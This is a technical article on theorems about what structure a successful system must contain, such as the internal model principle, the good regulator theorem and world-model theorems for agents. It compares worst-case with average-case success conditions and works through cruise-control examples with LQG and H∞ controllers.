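# Worst-case and average-case success conditions in theorems about what a successful system must contain

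## What does a theorem about necessary structure assume about success?

A necessity theorem is a mathematical result that any system meeting a stated standard of success at some task must have a certain internal structure, no matter who built it or how. The best-known examples come from the 1970s, in cybernetics and control theory, the fields that study how machines and organisms maintain a desired state. Later work applied the idea to living cells, and since 2024 artificial intelligence researchers have proved such theorems about agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals.

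The standard of success in the "if" half is the theorem's success condition, and changing it can change what the theorem shows a system must contain. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses a home thermostat as an example. A simple on/off thermostat lets the temperature swing back and forth in a narrow band around the target. If success means that the error shrinks to zero for any constant target, the thermostat fails, and it lacks the integrator (a component that adds up the error over time) that such success would require. Ruffini's criterion is looser, requiring only that the temperature record be easier to compress with the thermostat running than without it. The same thermostat meets this criterion, but this implies only that it very probably carries some information about the room and the weather.

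Many necessity theorems assume that a system succeeds in every case of some kind, such as every disturbance or every goal. People would like to apply these theorems to trained neural networks, but training reduces average loss, which doesn't guarantee success in every case. Whether the conclusions carry over depends on what each theorem assumes.

### The common form

Let ℓ(c) be a system's loss on case c, which is zero when the system performs perfectly and grows as it does worse. In a typical necessity theorem, if ℓ(c) is at most some allowed amount for every c in a class of cases, and certain side conditions hold, then the system contains structure M. Four families of results have this form.

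The internal model principle concerns disturbances, the outside influences that a system must counteract or adapt to. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, calls the principle a "mold" for many possible theorems. Roughly, a system whose error dies away under every external signal in a class must contain a subsystem that can generate all the signals in that class. For constant signals, this subsystem is typically an integrator. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the best-known version, for linear systems, in the mid-1970s. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) summarizes the principle as saying that exact regulation of an uncertain plant (the machine or process under control) requires the controller to include an internal model of the external signals.

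*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves the good regulator theorem. Among the regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible, the simplest acts as a fixed function of the regulated system's state, and in that sense is a model of the system.

Robust perfect adaptation is a related case in biology. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) describes how a cell's response to a stimulus can return to its earlier level while the stimulus persists. The adaptation is robust if it needs no fine-tuning of the cell's parameters. The review *Noise in Biomolecular Systems* (2022) reports a proof by Gupta and Khammash that, where two reaction rates define the level to which the system returns, perfect adaptation implies integral action somewhere in the reaction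 network. *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (Hirono, Gupta and Khammash, 2023) identifies the integral controllers behind each instance of robust perfect adaptation in general deterministic networks.

The newest family of theorems concerns world models. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it does nearly as well as possible after each of a large set of changes to that environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a range of goals instead of a range of changes to the environment. If an agent reliably achieves every goal up to some complexity, one can use its behaviour to compute approximately how the environment's state changes in response to actions.

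"Contains" has a different strength in each family. In the internal model principle, it means that the model is an actual dynamical part of the system. In the work of Richens and colleagues, it means that the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, determines the environment's transition probabilities to within some error. This is a claim about information and does not specify where the agent stores it or in what format.

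Success alone is also never enough to prove that a system contains a particular structure, so these theorems add conditions that exclude ways of succeeding without it. Sontag points out that a system that always outputs zero regulates perfectly and contains no model of anything. Francis and Wonham therefore require the regulation to survive arbitrary changes to the plant, while Sontag requires the output to register sudden changes in the input. Conant and Ashby need the word "simplest" because more complicated regulators can do equally well without being models. Richens and Everitt exclude tasks in which one policy is best in all environments. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal only at goals one step ahead gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities.

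### The three parts of a success condition

A success condition fixes which cases count, how much each one counts, and how much error it allows.

The cases may come as a plain list or class, or with a probability distribution over them. With a distribution, the cases that count are those in its support, the set of cases with positive probability. The probabilities themselves matter when a condition lets good performance on one case make up for bad performance on another. A worst-case condition does not, because it must hold for each case separately. An average-case condition does, because it constrains only the mean loss over the distribution, so a common case counts for more than a rare one. The third part is the tolerance, the amount of error the condition allows. A condition with zero tolerance is exact.

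Conant and Ashby give both a worst-case and an average-case criterion for a hunter shooting at a pheasant, where the disturbances are the bird's angle, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. Under the first, the hunter's brain is a good regulator if and only if the shot hits for all values of the disturbance. Under the second, the errors need only have a small enough root-mean-square (the square root of the average squared error), so a wild miss is allowed if enough other shots land close. Their theorem uses a third criterion, minimal entropy, where entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter.

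In many tasks no system can be perfect, so the tolerance has to be relative to the best achievable performance. Regret is the shortfall from that best. Richens and Everitt use the plain difference in expected utility. Others use a ratio. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines normalized regret as 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's probability of success and V* the highest achievable. The ratio gives more weight to shortfalls on hard goals. If the best agent reaches a goal 80% of the time and another reaches it 60% of the time, the difference is 0.2 and the normalized regret is 0.25. On a very hard goal, where the best agent succeeds 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, the difference is only 0.005 but the normalized regret is 0.5. A tolerance of 0.01 on the plain difference would therefore allow an agent that never reaches the hard goal.

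The phrase "for every" can range over quite different things, as the following table sets out.

| Result | What "for every" ranges over | Tolerance | Structure that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear internal model principle (Francis and Wonham) | Signals in a class; perturbations of the plant, though not of the controller | Zero: the error must vanish over time | A model of the external signals inside the controller |
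| Sontag's version | Signals in a class; initial states of the system | Zero, over time | A subsystem that generates every signal in the class |
| Conant and Ashby | Nothing: a fixed probability distribution over system states | Zero: entropy must be at its minimum | A function from system states to regulator actions |
| Hirono and colleagues | Generic choices of reaction kinetics | Zero, at steady state | Integral controllers |
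| Richens and Everitt | Mixtures of "local interventions", which alter a variable without regard to the others | Regret of at most δ in each | An approximate causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | Goals made of at most n successive sub-goals | Failure rate of at most δ relative to the best agent | Approximate transition probabilities |
| Nayebi | Nothing: a uniform average over a set of test goals | Mean normalized regret of at most δ | Transition probabilities that are accurate on average |

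Two cautions apply to the table. Richens and Everitt prove their result for "almost all" decision tasks, meaning that the theorem excludes certain finely tuned tasks. In the remaining tasks, the agent must still do well after every intervention on the list. Also, the class of tasks or goals in a theorem's statement can be much larger than the class its proof uses. Richens and colleagues state their condition for all goals up to depth n but note that the argument needs only a small subset of them, each a choice between two incompatible sub-goals.

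### From every case to the average

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) introduced the term "selection theorem" for a result about what kind of agent a process such as natural selection or machine-learning training will select for in a broad class of environments. A necessity theorem can serve as a selection theorem only if the process selects for the theorem's success condition, and ordinary training selects for low average loss. The follow-up post *Some existing selection theorems* applies the same condition to results about rational betting, saying that we can expect selection to produce the structure they predict if their assumptions fit the selection process and that process can find the better strategies.

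Suppose case x occurs with probability p(x) and the system's loss on it is ℓ(x). The expected loss is the sum of p(x)ℓ(x) over all cases. In the standard setting, developers cannot compute this sum, so they collect an i.i.d. sample, meaning cases drawn independently from one fixed distribution. They then use the average loss on the sample in place of the expected loss and adjust the system until that average is low.

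If the loss is at most τ on every case, the expected loss is at most τ as well, whatever the distribution. The reverse inference is the difficult one. Suppose that all one knows is that the expected loss is at most ε. Because no loss is negative, every term of the sum is at most the whole sum, so for any single case

p(x)ℓ(x) ≤ ε, and therefore ℓ(x) ≤ ε / p(x).

If losses are nonnegative and average ε, the loss on a case of probability p is at most ε/p. For example, with an average loss of 0.001, a case of probability 0.1 can have a loss of at most 0.01, but for a case of probability 0.0001 the bound is 10. If losses cannot exceed 1, a bound of 10 gives no information, and the system may fail that case completely. The same is true of every case whose probability is no greater than ε.

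When ε/p(x) is within the possible range of the loss, the average alone can't give a tighter bound on the loss for a case x. A system could have a loss of exactly ε/p(x) on x and zero on every other case, and its expected loss would be ε. A stronger bound needs a further assumption, such as that the system treats similar cases alike. Lowering the average also tightens the bound, but guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 on the case of probability 0.0001 would require cutting the average from 0.001 to 0.000001.

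The same reasoning is more informative when applied to groups of cases. Suppose 1,000 rare cases each have probability 0.0001, so together they make up a tenth of everything the system meets. If the average loss is 0.001, the system can fail completely on at most 10 of them. The average therefore limits how many rare cases can go wrong, without identifying which ones.

The average can also use weights w(x) in place of the natural probabilities. The bound on case x then becomes ε/w(x), so shifting weight toward rare cases tightens the bound on them and loosens it on common ones. Equal weights still give weak bounds when there are many cases. Nayebi's theorem averages uniformly over test goals, one for each combination of starting state, action, next state and threshold. In a toy environment with 10 states, 2 actions and thresholds from 0 to 50, there are 10,200 goals. A mean regret of 0.001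 then bounds the regret on any one goal by 10.2, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. Nayebi's conclusion therefore concerns the mean error over transitions, and the error on any single transition could be large.

### Where the two conditions agree

When ε is zero, the pointwise bound becomes ℓ(x) ≤ 0 for every case with positive probability. For a discrete distribution, zero expected loss is therefore equivalent to perfect performance on every case in the support, even one that turns up once in a billion draws. (For a continuous distribution, the equivalence holds outside a set of total probability zero.) So an exact theorem that assumes success on every case in the support loses nothing by assuming zero average loss instead.

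Worst-case and average-case success can differ in three ways. The first is missing support, where some cases have probability zero. If a regulator only ever meets constant disturbances, its loss on sinusoidal ones never enters the average. The internal model principle then gives reason to expect an integrator, but not the oscillator that a sinusoid of fixed frequency would require, even if average performance is perfect.

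With non-zero tolerance, the gap exists even with full support, as the figures above illustrate. It is worse if the support is infinite, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so become arbitrarily small. For any positive ε, there are then cases on which the pointwise bound places no constraint. Rare events can also limit worst-case theorems, because they can occur within a single case. Richens and colleagues require competence on every goal, but they find that with any non-zero failure rate, or any finite limit on the length of goals, there can be low-probability transitions that the agent need not have learned.

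The last source is finite data. A developer can drive the loss to zero on a sample, but the equivalence above concerns the whole distribution. A sample of 1,000 independent cases will miss a particular case of probability 0.0001 about nine times in ten, and zero loss on the sample puts no limit on the loss for a case it missed.

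## Which disturbances must a regulator be able to reproduce?

The internal model principle requires the error to vanish completely. Its linear version is simple enough that one can work out by hand what happens when "every disturbance" becomes "disturbances on average". Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved it for regulators that stay stable and on target despite small changes in certain parameters of the system. Such a regulator must also feed back the regulated variable, and its internal model has to cover reference signals as well as disturbances. (A reference signal is a moving target. Following one exactly poses much the same mathematical problem as cancelling a disturbance, so the rest of this discussion is mostly about disturbances.)

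When a car on cruise control climbs a long, steady hill, the engine has to keep supplying extra force. If the car holds its set speed exactly, the speed error is zero and gives the controller no information about the hill, so the extra force must come from something stored in the controller. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, defines a controller as having error feedback if, as long as regulation is perfect, its next state depends only on its present state. If such a controller still cancels the disturbance at every moment, it must be running a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Wonham proves this for systems made of plain finite sets and functions. His proof also assumes that the whole system settles into a regime where its state is determined by the state of the disturbance process, and that the disturbance process's state has a detectable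 effect on the controller.

Control theorists call the imagined process that generates the disturbances the exosystem. For constant disturbances its equation is dw/dt = 0, so its state w keeps its starting value. For sinusoids of frequency ω it has two states, with dw₁/dt = ωw₂ and dw₂/dt = −ωw₁. These equations fix the frequency, but the starting state determines the amplitude and phase, as the KTH lecture notes *Output regulation and internal model principle* point out. "Every disturbance in the class" therefore means "every starting state of the exosystem". A mode is an elementary signal that an exosystem can produce, such as a constant or a sinusoid of one frequency.

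### From vanishing error to an internal model

Sontag gives a short proof for linear systems using transfer functions, which turn differential equations into algebra by letting a variable s stand for differentiation. A linear system becomes a ratio of two polynomials, N(s)/D(s), which multiplies the input to give the output. Here the input is the disturbance d, the output is the error y, and the ratio describes the whole loop of plant and controller.

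The roots of D, the system's poles, determine which signals the system can produce without any input. With a pole at s = 0 it can hold a constant, and with poles at s = ±iω it can sustain a sinusoid of frequency ω. Poles with negative real parts produce signals that die away. The roots of N, the system's zeros, determine which signals the system blocks. For example, if a stable system has a zero at s = 0, its response to a constant input decays to zero.

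The argument has five steps.

1. Write the exosystem as 1/E(s). For constants E is s, for sinusoids of frequency ω it is s² + ω², and for an exosystem that can produce both it is the product of the two.
2. The error has to fade for every starting state of the exosystem. This is equivalent to requiring that the exosystem and the system in series, N/(E·D), have only poles with negative real parts.
3. The disturbances persist, so no root of E has a negative real part. These roots can't remain as poles of the series, and only N can cancel them. So N = E·N₀ for some polynomial N₀, which means that the system has a zero at every pole of the exosystem.
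4. Divide D by N to get D = aN + b, where the remainder b has a lower degree than N. The equation y = (N/D)d then rearranges to y = (1/a)(d − (b/N)y). This describes a feedback loop in which a block b/N receives the error, and the loop subtracts the block's output from the disturbance. The zeros of the original system are now the poles of the feedback block.
5. Since N contains the factor E, so does the denominator of the feedback block. One part of the block therefore obeys the same differential equation as the exosystem and can generate every disturbance in the class.

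The cruise control example illustrates the steps. Let x be the car's deviation from its set speed, and suppose that dx/dt = −x + d + v, where d is the pull of the hill and v is the extra engine force. The car's transfer function is then 1/(s+1). Suppose the controller integrates the error, applying v = −k∫x dt for some positive k. The transfer function from hill to error is then s/(s² + s + k), which has a zero at s = 0, as step 3 requires. Dividing s² + s + k by s gives a = s + 1 and b = k, so the forward part of the loop is 1/(s+1) and the feedback block is k/s. These are the car and the integrator, recovered from a formula that describes only their joint behaviour.

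Step 3 also explains why only persistent modes matter. A disturbance that decays, like a gust of wind, has a root with negative real part, which can stay in the series harmlessly. The disturbance's effect on any stable system eventually dies out, so success on it doesn't imply that the system contains a model of it. According to the lecture notes, if all the external signals decay, the regulation problem reduces to ordinary stabilization. Growing signals also count as persistent. A ramp, for example, has E = s² and requires two integrators.

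### Every disturbance and every plant

The principle says "for every" twice. One clause ranges over disturbances and the other over changes to the plant, and they do different jobs.

The class of disturbances determines which modes appear in the model. The integral controller above is perfect on constant slopes, but it can do worse than no controller on rolling hills. With k = 2, it passes a sinusoid of frequency √2 to the error at full strength, while the car without a controller passes only 58% of it. If the class of disturbances also included that sinusoid, the controller would need a second component, an oscillator of frequency √2.

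The clause about the plant excludes cancellation that depends on exact tuning. Suppose the car has a sensor that measures the slope directly, and the controller sets v = −d. The engine then cancels the hill, so the error is zero for every disturbance. The car measures slopes but contains nothing that generates them. This is a concrete form of Sontag's counterexample, the system whose output is always zero. The proof fails at step 4, which divides by N, because N is zero.

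If the engine delivers only 90% of the commanded force, the sensor-based controller leaves a tenth of the hill's force uncancelled, and the car settles at a deviation of 0.1d. With the integral controller, the transfer function changes from s/(s² + s + k) to s/(s² + s + 0.9k). The zero at s = 0 remains, so the error still vanishes. Francis and Wonham's requirement that regulation survive changes to the plant therefore rules out the sensor-based controller but not the integral one.

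Sontag drops this requirement mainly for biological reasons. For the network that controls a bacterium's motors, he notes, the requirement would mean that the cell adapts perfectly even with arbitrary direct connections between the external chemical and the motor signals, which seems hard to check by experiment. His signal-detection condition is that the output must register sudden changes in the input. For a linear system, this only requires that the transfer function not be identically zero. An engineer would usually prefer the driver not to notice the hill at all, but a cell often has to detect a signal before returning to its default state.

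The replacement has a drawback, which a small change to the example shows. Suppose the slope sensor is sluggish, so that its reading z follows dz/dt = −z + d, and the controller sets v = −z. When a hill begins, the car slows a little and then recovers completely. The transfer function is s/(s+1)², which isn't identically zero, so the signal-detection condition holds and Sontag's theorem applies. The internal model is the difference z − x, which changes at rate x and so integrates the error, although no part of the car was designed as an integrator. But this integrator depends on tuning. If the engine delivers 90% of the requested force, the error settles at 0.1d again. Signal detection thus guarantees an integrator in the system as a whole, after a change of variables, but not one in the controller or one that survives changes to the plant.

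How much structure the plant clause forces depends on how many plants it covers. Laakkonen (2017), in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems*, requires the controller to regulate every plant it stabilizes. All the persistent dynamics of the signal generator must then appear in every element of the controller, which for a plant with several inputs and outputs is a matrix of transfer functions. Laakkonen's proof of necessity uses only reference signals, and he warns that the condition may be too strong if there are only disturbances to reject. Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, consider a smaller class of plant changes, since some changes may be unrealistic. They report that in some such cases a robust controller doesn't need a full internal model.

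### Zero error on average

Suppose we know only that the mean-square error is zero when the exosystem's starting state is drawn from some probability distribution. In the linear theory, this is almost as strong as success on every disturbance.

In a stable linear loop, the effect of the starting state of the plant and controller dies out. In the resulting steady state, their variables are fixed linear functions of the exosystem's state w, and so is the error, which means y(t) = Mw(t) for some matrix M. The exosystem is also linear, so w(t) = F(t)w₀, where w₀ is its starting state and F(t) is an invertible matrix. The steady-state error is therefore y(t) = MF(t)w₀, which is linear in w₀.

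Let Σ be the covariance matrix of w₀ and λ its smallest eigenvalue, which is the variance of w₀ in the direction where it varies least. The mean of |y(t)|² is at least λ times the sum of the squared entries of MF(t). If Σ is non-singular, λ is positive, so a mean-square error of zero implies that MF(t) is zero. Since F(t) is invertible, M is zero too. The error is then zero for every starting state, including those that the distribution never produces.

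In a linear system, success in the cases that occur extends to those that don't. This goes further than the general rule that zero average loss implies perfect performance on the support of the distribution. If a linear car meets only slopes with gradients between 4% and 6%, and the error always vanishes, it would also handle a slope of 40%. A real engine would run out of power, but that is a nonlinearity. Success from a finite number of starting states is enough, provided that they vary in every direction.

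The argument can't extend success to modes that the distribution never excites. If the exosystem can produce both constants and a sinusoid, but the sinusoid's amplitude is always zero, then Σ is singular, λ is zero, and the argument applies only to the constants.

Wonham's version for finite sets does not assume linearity. If regulation is perfect only on the exosystem states that actually occur, the same reasoning shows that the regulator must copy the exosystem's dynamics on those states, but it does not establish anything about other states. The Alignment Forum post *The Internal Model Principle* explains this abstract version, motivated by the question of whether the principle counts as a selection theorem. If it does, a process that selected for perfect average regulation would favour regulators that model the disturbances used in selection.

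The covariance argument also gives a bound when the error isn't quite zero. If the mean-square error is at most ε at every time in the steady state, then for any starting state w₀

|y(t)|² ≤ (ε/λ)|w₀|².

This resembles the pointwise bound ε/p, with the variance λ in place of the probability p. A mode that appears rarely or faintly has a small variance, so the average depends little on how well the system handles it.

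### When some error is allowed

If we replace the integrator controlling the car, 1/(s+1), with a controller that has no memory, v = −19x, the equation becomes dx/dt = −20x + d. On a constant slope the error then settles at d/20, which is 5% of its value without control. The transfer function from d to x is 1/(s+20), which has no zeros, so Sontag's division leaves an empty feedback block and the loop contains no internal model.

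The controller works without one because the error never quite reaches zero. With d = 1, the remaining error of 0.05 produces an engine force of −0.95, which cancels 95% of the hill's effect. The controller uses this error as a continuing measurement of the slope, which an exact regulator could not do because it leaves no error to measure.

The controller also succeeds in the worst case. For any disturbance that stays between −1 and 1, whether constant, sinusoidal or irregular, the size of the error is at most 0.05 plus an amount that shrinks to zero. A system can therefore succeed on every bounded disturbance, to within 5%, without a model of any of them. The need for an internal model came from requiring zero error. As Wonham recounts, the classical theory of linear feedback, well established by the 1930s, already implied that error feedback alone can reduce the final error only with high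 gain. Adding an internal model brings the final error to exactly zero with moderate gain.

An average-case condition with some tolerance is even weaker for rare modes. Suppose a sinusoid of amplitude 1 is present with probability p, and the mean-square error may be at most 0.001. If the loop passes the sinusoid to the error with gain g, the error has amplitude g and its square averages g²/2 over a cycle. The condition is then p·g²/2 ≤ 0.001, so g can be at most √(0.002/p). This is the covariance bound with λ = p/2, the value for a sinusoid of random phase present with probability p.

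We can translate this limit into a requirement on the controller. Let P be the plant's transfer function and C the controller's. If the disturbance d enters with the control force, the error is y = d/(1/P + C). To keep the gain from disturbance to error below g at a given frequency, the controller's gain there must be at least 1/g − 1/|P|. For slow sinusoids, which the car passes on almost unchanged, |P| is close to 1, so the minimum is about 1/g − 1.

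| Probability that the sinusoid is present | Allowed gain from disturbance to error | Controller gain needed at a slow frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | about 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | about 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.41 | none |

In the last row the error may be larger than the disturbance, so the controller can ignore the sinusoid. If all three sinusoids belong to the same task, at different frequencies, their mean-square errors add up and the total can't exceed 0.001, so the system can't be at the limit on all three. It could still leave the rarest one uncorrected (a gain of 1), with gains of 0.2 and 0.025 on the other two.

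The common sinusoid doesn't require an internal model either. A memoryless gain of 21 passes every sinusoid at no more than 1/22 of its strength, which gives a mean-square error of about 0.00094 for the three together. The gain that the controller needs at the disturbance's frequency, 1/g − 1/|P|, grows without limit as the allowed g shrinks to zero. An infinite gain at one frequency is a pole there, which is an internal model of that mode, so the principle still holds in the limit. For any positive tolerance, a large finite gain is enough, and the formula allows the controller to have the same gain at all other frequencies.

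The need for stability may limit the gain. Suppose the plant consists of three copies of 1/(s+1) in a row, so that the control force acts with more delay. A memoryless gain of 8 or more then makes the loop oscillate without dying down, so a memoryless controller can't get the error on a constant disturbance below about 11%. To reach 5%, the controller has to respond differently to different frequencies. The leaky integrator 0.5/(s + 0.025) does this by accumulating the error while gradually discounting past error. It keeps the loop stable and leaves an error of 4.8%. With no input, its output fades over about 40 time units instead of staying constant, so it is an approximate model of constant disturbances. Other designs can reach 5% too, such as a controller that also reacts to how fast the error is changing. But approximate internal models become useful when high gain makes the loop unstable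 or amplifies measurement noise, which optimal control theory takes into account.

A tolerance also weakens the clause about the plant. Suppose the controller reads the slope and sets v = −d, and engine strength varies from car to car around its nominal value with a standard deviation of 3%. On a constant slope with d = 1, the mean-square error is 0.0009, so the tuned controller stays within the same allowance of 0.001. Exact cancellation on every car would require an integrator or something equivalent.

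### Nonlinear plants

A designer may be unable to achieve exact regulation of a nonlinear system. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2021), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, distinguish three goals by how much error may remain after a long time. Approximate regulation allows an error up to some bound ε. Asymptotic regulation sets ε to zero, and corresponds to the exact condition used so far. Practical regulation means that the designer can make ε as small as desired, though not zero, by adjusting some controller parameters. The memoryless cruise control achieves practical regulation of constant slopes, since raising its gain from 19 to 99 lowers the error from 5% to 1%.

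In the linear case, exact regulation is robust to changes in the plant's parameters, as long as the plant stays linear, the loop stays stable and the exosystem doesn't change. Bin and colleagues explain that a stable linear loop driven by an exosystem always settles into signals at the exosystem's frequencies. Changing the plant's parameters changes the amplitudes and phases of these signals, but the internal model can generate any amplitude and phase at those frequencies, so the error still goes to zero.

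A nonlinear plant creates new frequencies. For example, a component that squares its input turns a sinusoid into a constant plus a sinusoid of twice the frequency. To hold the error at zero, the regulator may have to generate these extra signals, even though they are not modes of the exosystem. The signals it must model then depend on the plant as well as on the disturbances.

Bin and colleagues recall an earlier result that every plant in a broad class of nonlinear plants with one input and one output has a finite-dimensional regulator (one whose state is a finite list of numbers) that is exact when the plant matches its nominal equations. They then show that robustness can fail even for the very simple plant dx/dt = w₁ + u, where u is the control, x is the error, and w₁ is a sinusoid of known frequency, amplitude and phase. The plant may differ slightly from this form, so that dx/dt = w₁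 + q(w) + u, where q is an unknown continuous function of the exosystem's state that never exceeds a small bound.

The proof is a dimension count. To keep x at zero, the control must equal −w₁ − q(w) at all times. With a suitable q, q(w(t)) can equal any combination of a constant and sinusoids at the first N multiples of the basic frequency, as long as the coefficients are small enough. Such a combination has 2N + 1 free coefficients. The regulator and the exosystem together have some fixed number m of state variables, and the signals they can generate depend only on the initial values of those variables. If the equations are smooth, m initial values can't produce every signal in a family with more than m independent coefficients. For any regulator, one can choose N so that 2N + 1 exceeds m. So no smooth finite-dimensional regulator stays exact under all these small changes to the plant,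 however small the bound on q.

This example has only one disturbance, which the designer knows completely, so all the difficulty comes from the clause about the plant. A necessity theorem that assumed exact regulation for every such change in the plant would not constrain any smooth finite-dimensional regulator, because none meets its success condition.

Constant disturbances are an exception. A stable nonlinear system that receives a constant input can settle at an equilibrium, where every signal is constant, so no new frequencies arise. Bin and colleagues note that integral action therefore remains exact under small constant disturbances and small changes to the plant, provided the nominal loop returns to equilibrium exponentially fast after a small push.

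For other periodic disturbances they recommend a weaker goal, which is to remove only certain frequencies from the error. A regulator with a linear internal model of a constant and the first d multiples of a basic frequency has 2d + 1 internal-model states for each error signal. If the loop remains stable and its internal model settles into a periodic signal with the basic period, the error contains none of the modelled frequencies, even when small changes make the plant nonlinear. Higher frequencies can remain. With seven states, for example, the regulator removes the constant part and the first three multiples of the basic frequency from one error signal. This result again links an internal model to exact success, but only for certain components of the error.

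The impossibility result covers only smooth, finite-dimensional regulators. Bin and colleagues leave open whether regulation could stay exact with a controller that switches abruptly between modes of operation, or with an infinite-dimensional one, such as a nonlinear version of repetitive control. They add that implementing either may require approximations that bring back some error.

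## Do average-case and worst-case control design yield different regulators?

The memoryless controller and the leaky integrator can both meet a 5% tolerance, so an engineer needs more than a tolerance to choose between them. Engineers usually choose the regulator that minimizes a norm, a number that measures how strongly disturbances affect the system. The H2 norm averages this effect over disturbances, and the H∞ norm ("H-infinity") takes the worst case.

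### The two norms

Let G be the transfer function from the disturbances w to the signals z that should stay small, with the controller running. These signals normally include the control effort as well as the error, since otherwise the best design would use unlimited force. For a single disturbance and a single output, the norms are

‖G‖₂² = (1/2π) ∫ |G(iω)|² dω, over all frequencies ω from −∞ to ∞,

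‖G‖∞ = the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of |G(iω)| over all ω.

When w is white noise of unit intensity, a random disturbance with equal power at every frequency, ‖G‖₂² is the average power of z. The square of the H∞ norm is the largest possible ratio of output energy to disturbance energy, where a signal's energy is the integral of its square over time. Doyle, Glover and colleagues (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, explain that the H2 norm suits disturbances with a known power spectrum, while the H∞ norm suits disturbances for which only a bound on the (weighted) energy is known.

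Suppose |G| has a peak of height 10 over a band 0.01 rad/s wide, so the H∞ norm is at least 10. Counting the matching band at negative frequencies, the peak adds 2 × 0.01 × 10²/2π, or about 0.32, to the squared H2 norm. A peak of height 100 over a band of 0.0001 rad/s adds the same amount, so a small H2 norm does not limit the height of a narrow peak. The width of the band corresponds to the probability p in the pointwise bound ε/p.

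### The regulator that is best on average

Minimizing the H2 norm is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, which control theorists studied heavily in the 1960s. Write the plant as dx/dt = Ax + B₁w + Bu, where x lists its state variables and u is the control. The controller receives measurements y, equal to Cx plus noise. If every sensor is noisy, every control costs something and some standard side conditions hold, the optimal controller is unique. One can write it as

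dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂), with u = −Kx̂.

The equation for x̂ is a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements. Its first two terms are the plant's own equation without the disturbance, so the filter runs a copy of the plant. The last term corrects the copy whenever its predicted measurement differs from the real one. The feedback gain K is the one that would be optimal if the controller could measure the state exactly.

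In the cruise control example the car obeys dx/dt = −x + d + v. Let the hill's force d be white noise of unit intensity, and let the cost be the average of x² + v²/399. If the controller measures x exactly, the optimum is v = −19x, the same memoryless controller that leaves a 5% error on constant slopes. If the measurement has noise of intensity 1/399, the filter gain is also 19, and the optimal controller is

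dx̂/dt = −x̂ + v + 19(y − x̂), with v = −19x̂.

This regulator's transfer function is −361/(s + 39). It has no pole at zero, so it isn't an integrator, and on a constant slope it leaves 9.8% of the error the car would have without control.

### The regulator for the worst disturbance

Doyle, Glover and colleagues describe all the controllers that keep the H∞ norm below a chosen bound γ. Such controllers exist only if two matrix equations (Riccati equations) have suitable solutions and the product of the two solutions isn't too large. The simplest member of the family, which they call the central controller, is

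dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + B₁ŵ + L(y − Cx̂), with u = −Kx̂ and ŵ = γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx̂,

where X solves one of the Riccati equations. The controller is again a running copy of the plant with a correction, and it has as many state variables as the plant. The new term ŵ is an estimate of the worst disturbance for the current state, so the copy evolves as though an opponent were pushing it.

The values of K and L also differ from the LQG ones. Unlike their LQG counterparts, the H∞ feedback gain depends on where disturbances enter the plant, and the H∞ filter depends on which output the designer wants to keep small. As γ grows, ŵ shrinks to zero and the central controller approaches the LQG controller.

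The car with exact measurements shows how much the designs can differ. The worst-case gain in this table includes both the error and the weighted control effort.

| Bound γ | Feedback gain | Average cost (squared H2 norm) | Worst-case gain (H∞ norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the LQG optimum) | 19 | 0.0476 | 0.0690 |
| 0.10 | 21.8 | 0.0480 | 0.0649 |
| 0.06 | 33.1 | 0.0549 | 0.0568 |
| 0.05 (the lowest achievable) | 399 | 0.500 | 0.0500 |

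With a bound of 0.06, the worst-case gain falls by 18% and the average cost rises by 15%. Lowering the bound to 0.05 makes the average cost more than ten times as large. The four regulators therefore differ greatly in their numbers, but all are constant multiples of x and none contains an integrator. The H∞ condition allows a finite gain, so it tolerates a non-zero error even on a constant slope.

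*Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis* (Sharifi Kolarijani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) studies discrete-time linear systems whose controller observes the full state. The disturbances at different times are independent draws from one unknown distribution with zero mean, and the designer minimizes the cost under the worst distribution in a given set. If the distributions in the set have bounded second moments, every gain that is optimal for ordinary white noise is also optimal here. The cost depends on the disturbance only through its covariance, so rare violent jolts and frequent mild ones with the same covariance produce the same cost. Changing the covariance changes the guaranteed performance but not the best gain.

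The answer changes if disturbances can be correlated over time. *The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (Hajar, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) allows any distribution of the whole disturbance sequence within a fixed distance of a nominal one. The optimal controller under this worst-case condition has no state-space form with finitely many variables, so it needs more memory than any finite copy of the plant provides, although a finite controller can approximate it.

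### Does optimality on average force a plant model?

It does so in a limited sense. Because the LQG optimum is unique, any optimal controller must have the same input-output behaviour as the filter and gain above, so it can be described as a plant copy with a correction. But the copy needn't be a separate, identifiable part of the controller. A circuit implementing −361/(s + 39) has a single state that decays at rate 39, whereas the car's state decays at rate 1. The 39 is the sum of the car's rate and the two gains of 19.

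The same controller can also be optimal for another plant, such as a car without drag, with dx/dt = d + v. For suitable weights and noise levels, its optimal gains are 23.9 for feedback and 15.1 for the filter. These add up to 39 and multiply to 361, so the optimal controller is again −361/(s + 39). To work out the plant from the controller, one must also know the cost and noise for which it is optimal.

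The regulator needs a filter because the measurements are noisy and incomplete. With exact measurements of the whole state, the optimal regulator is a constant gain, a fixed set of numbers with no internal simulation.

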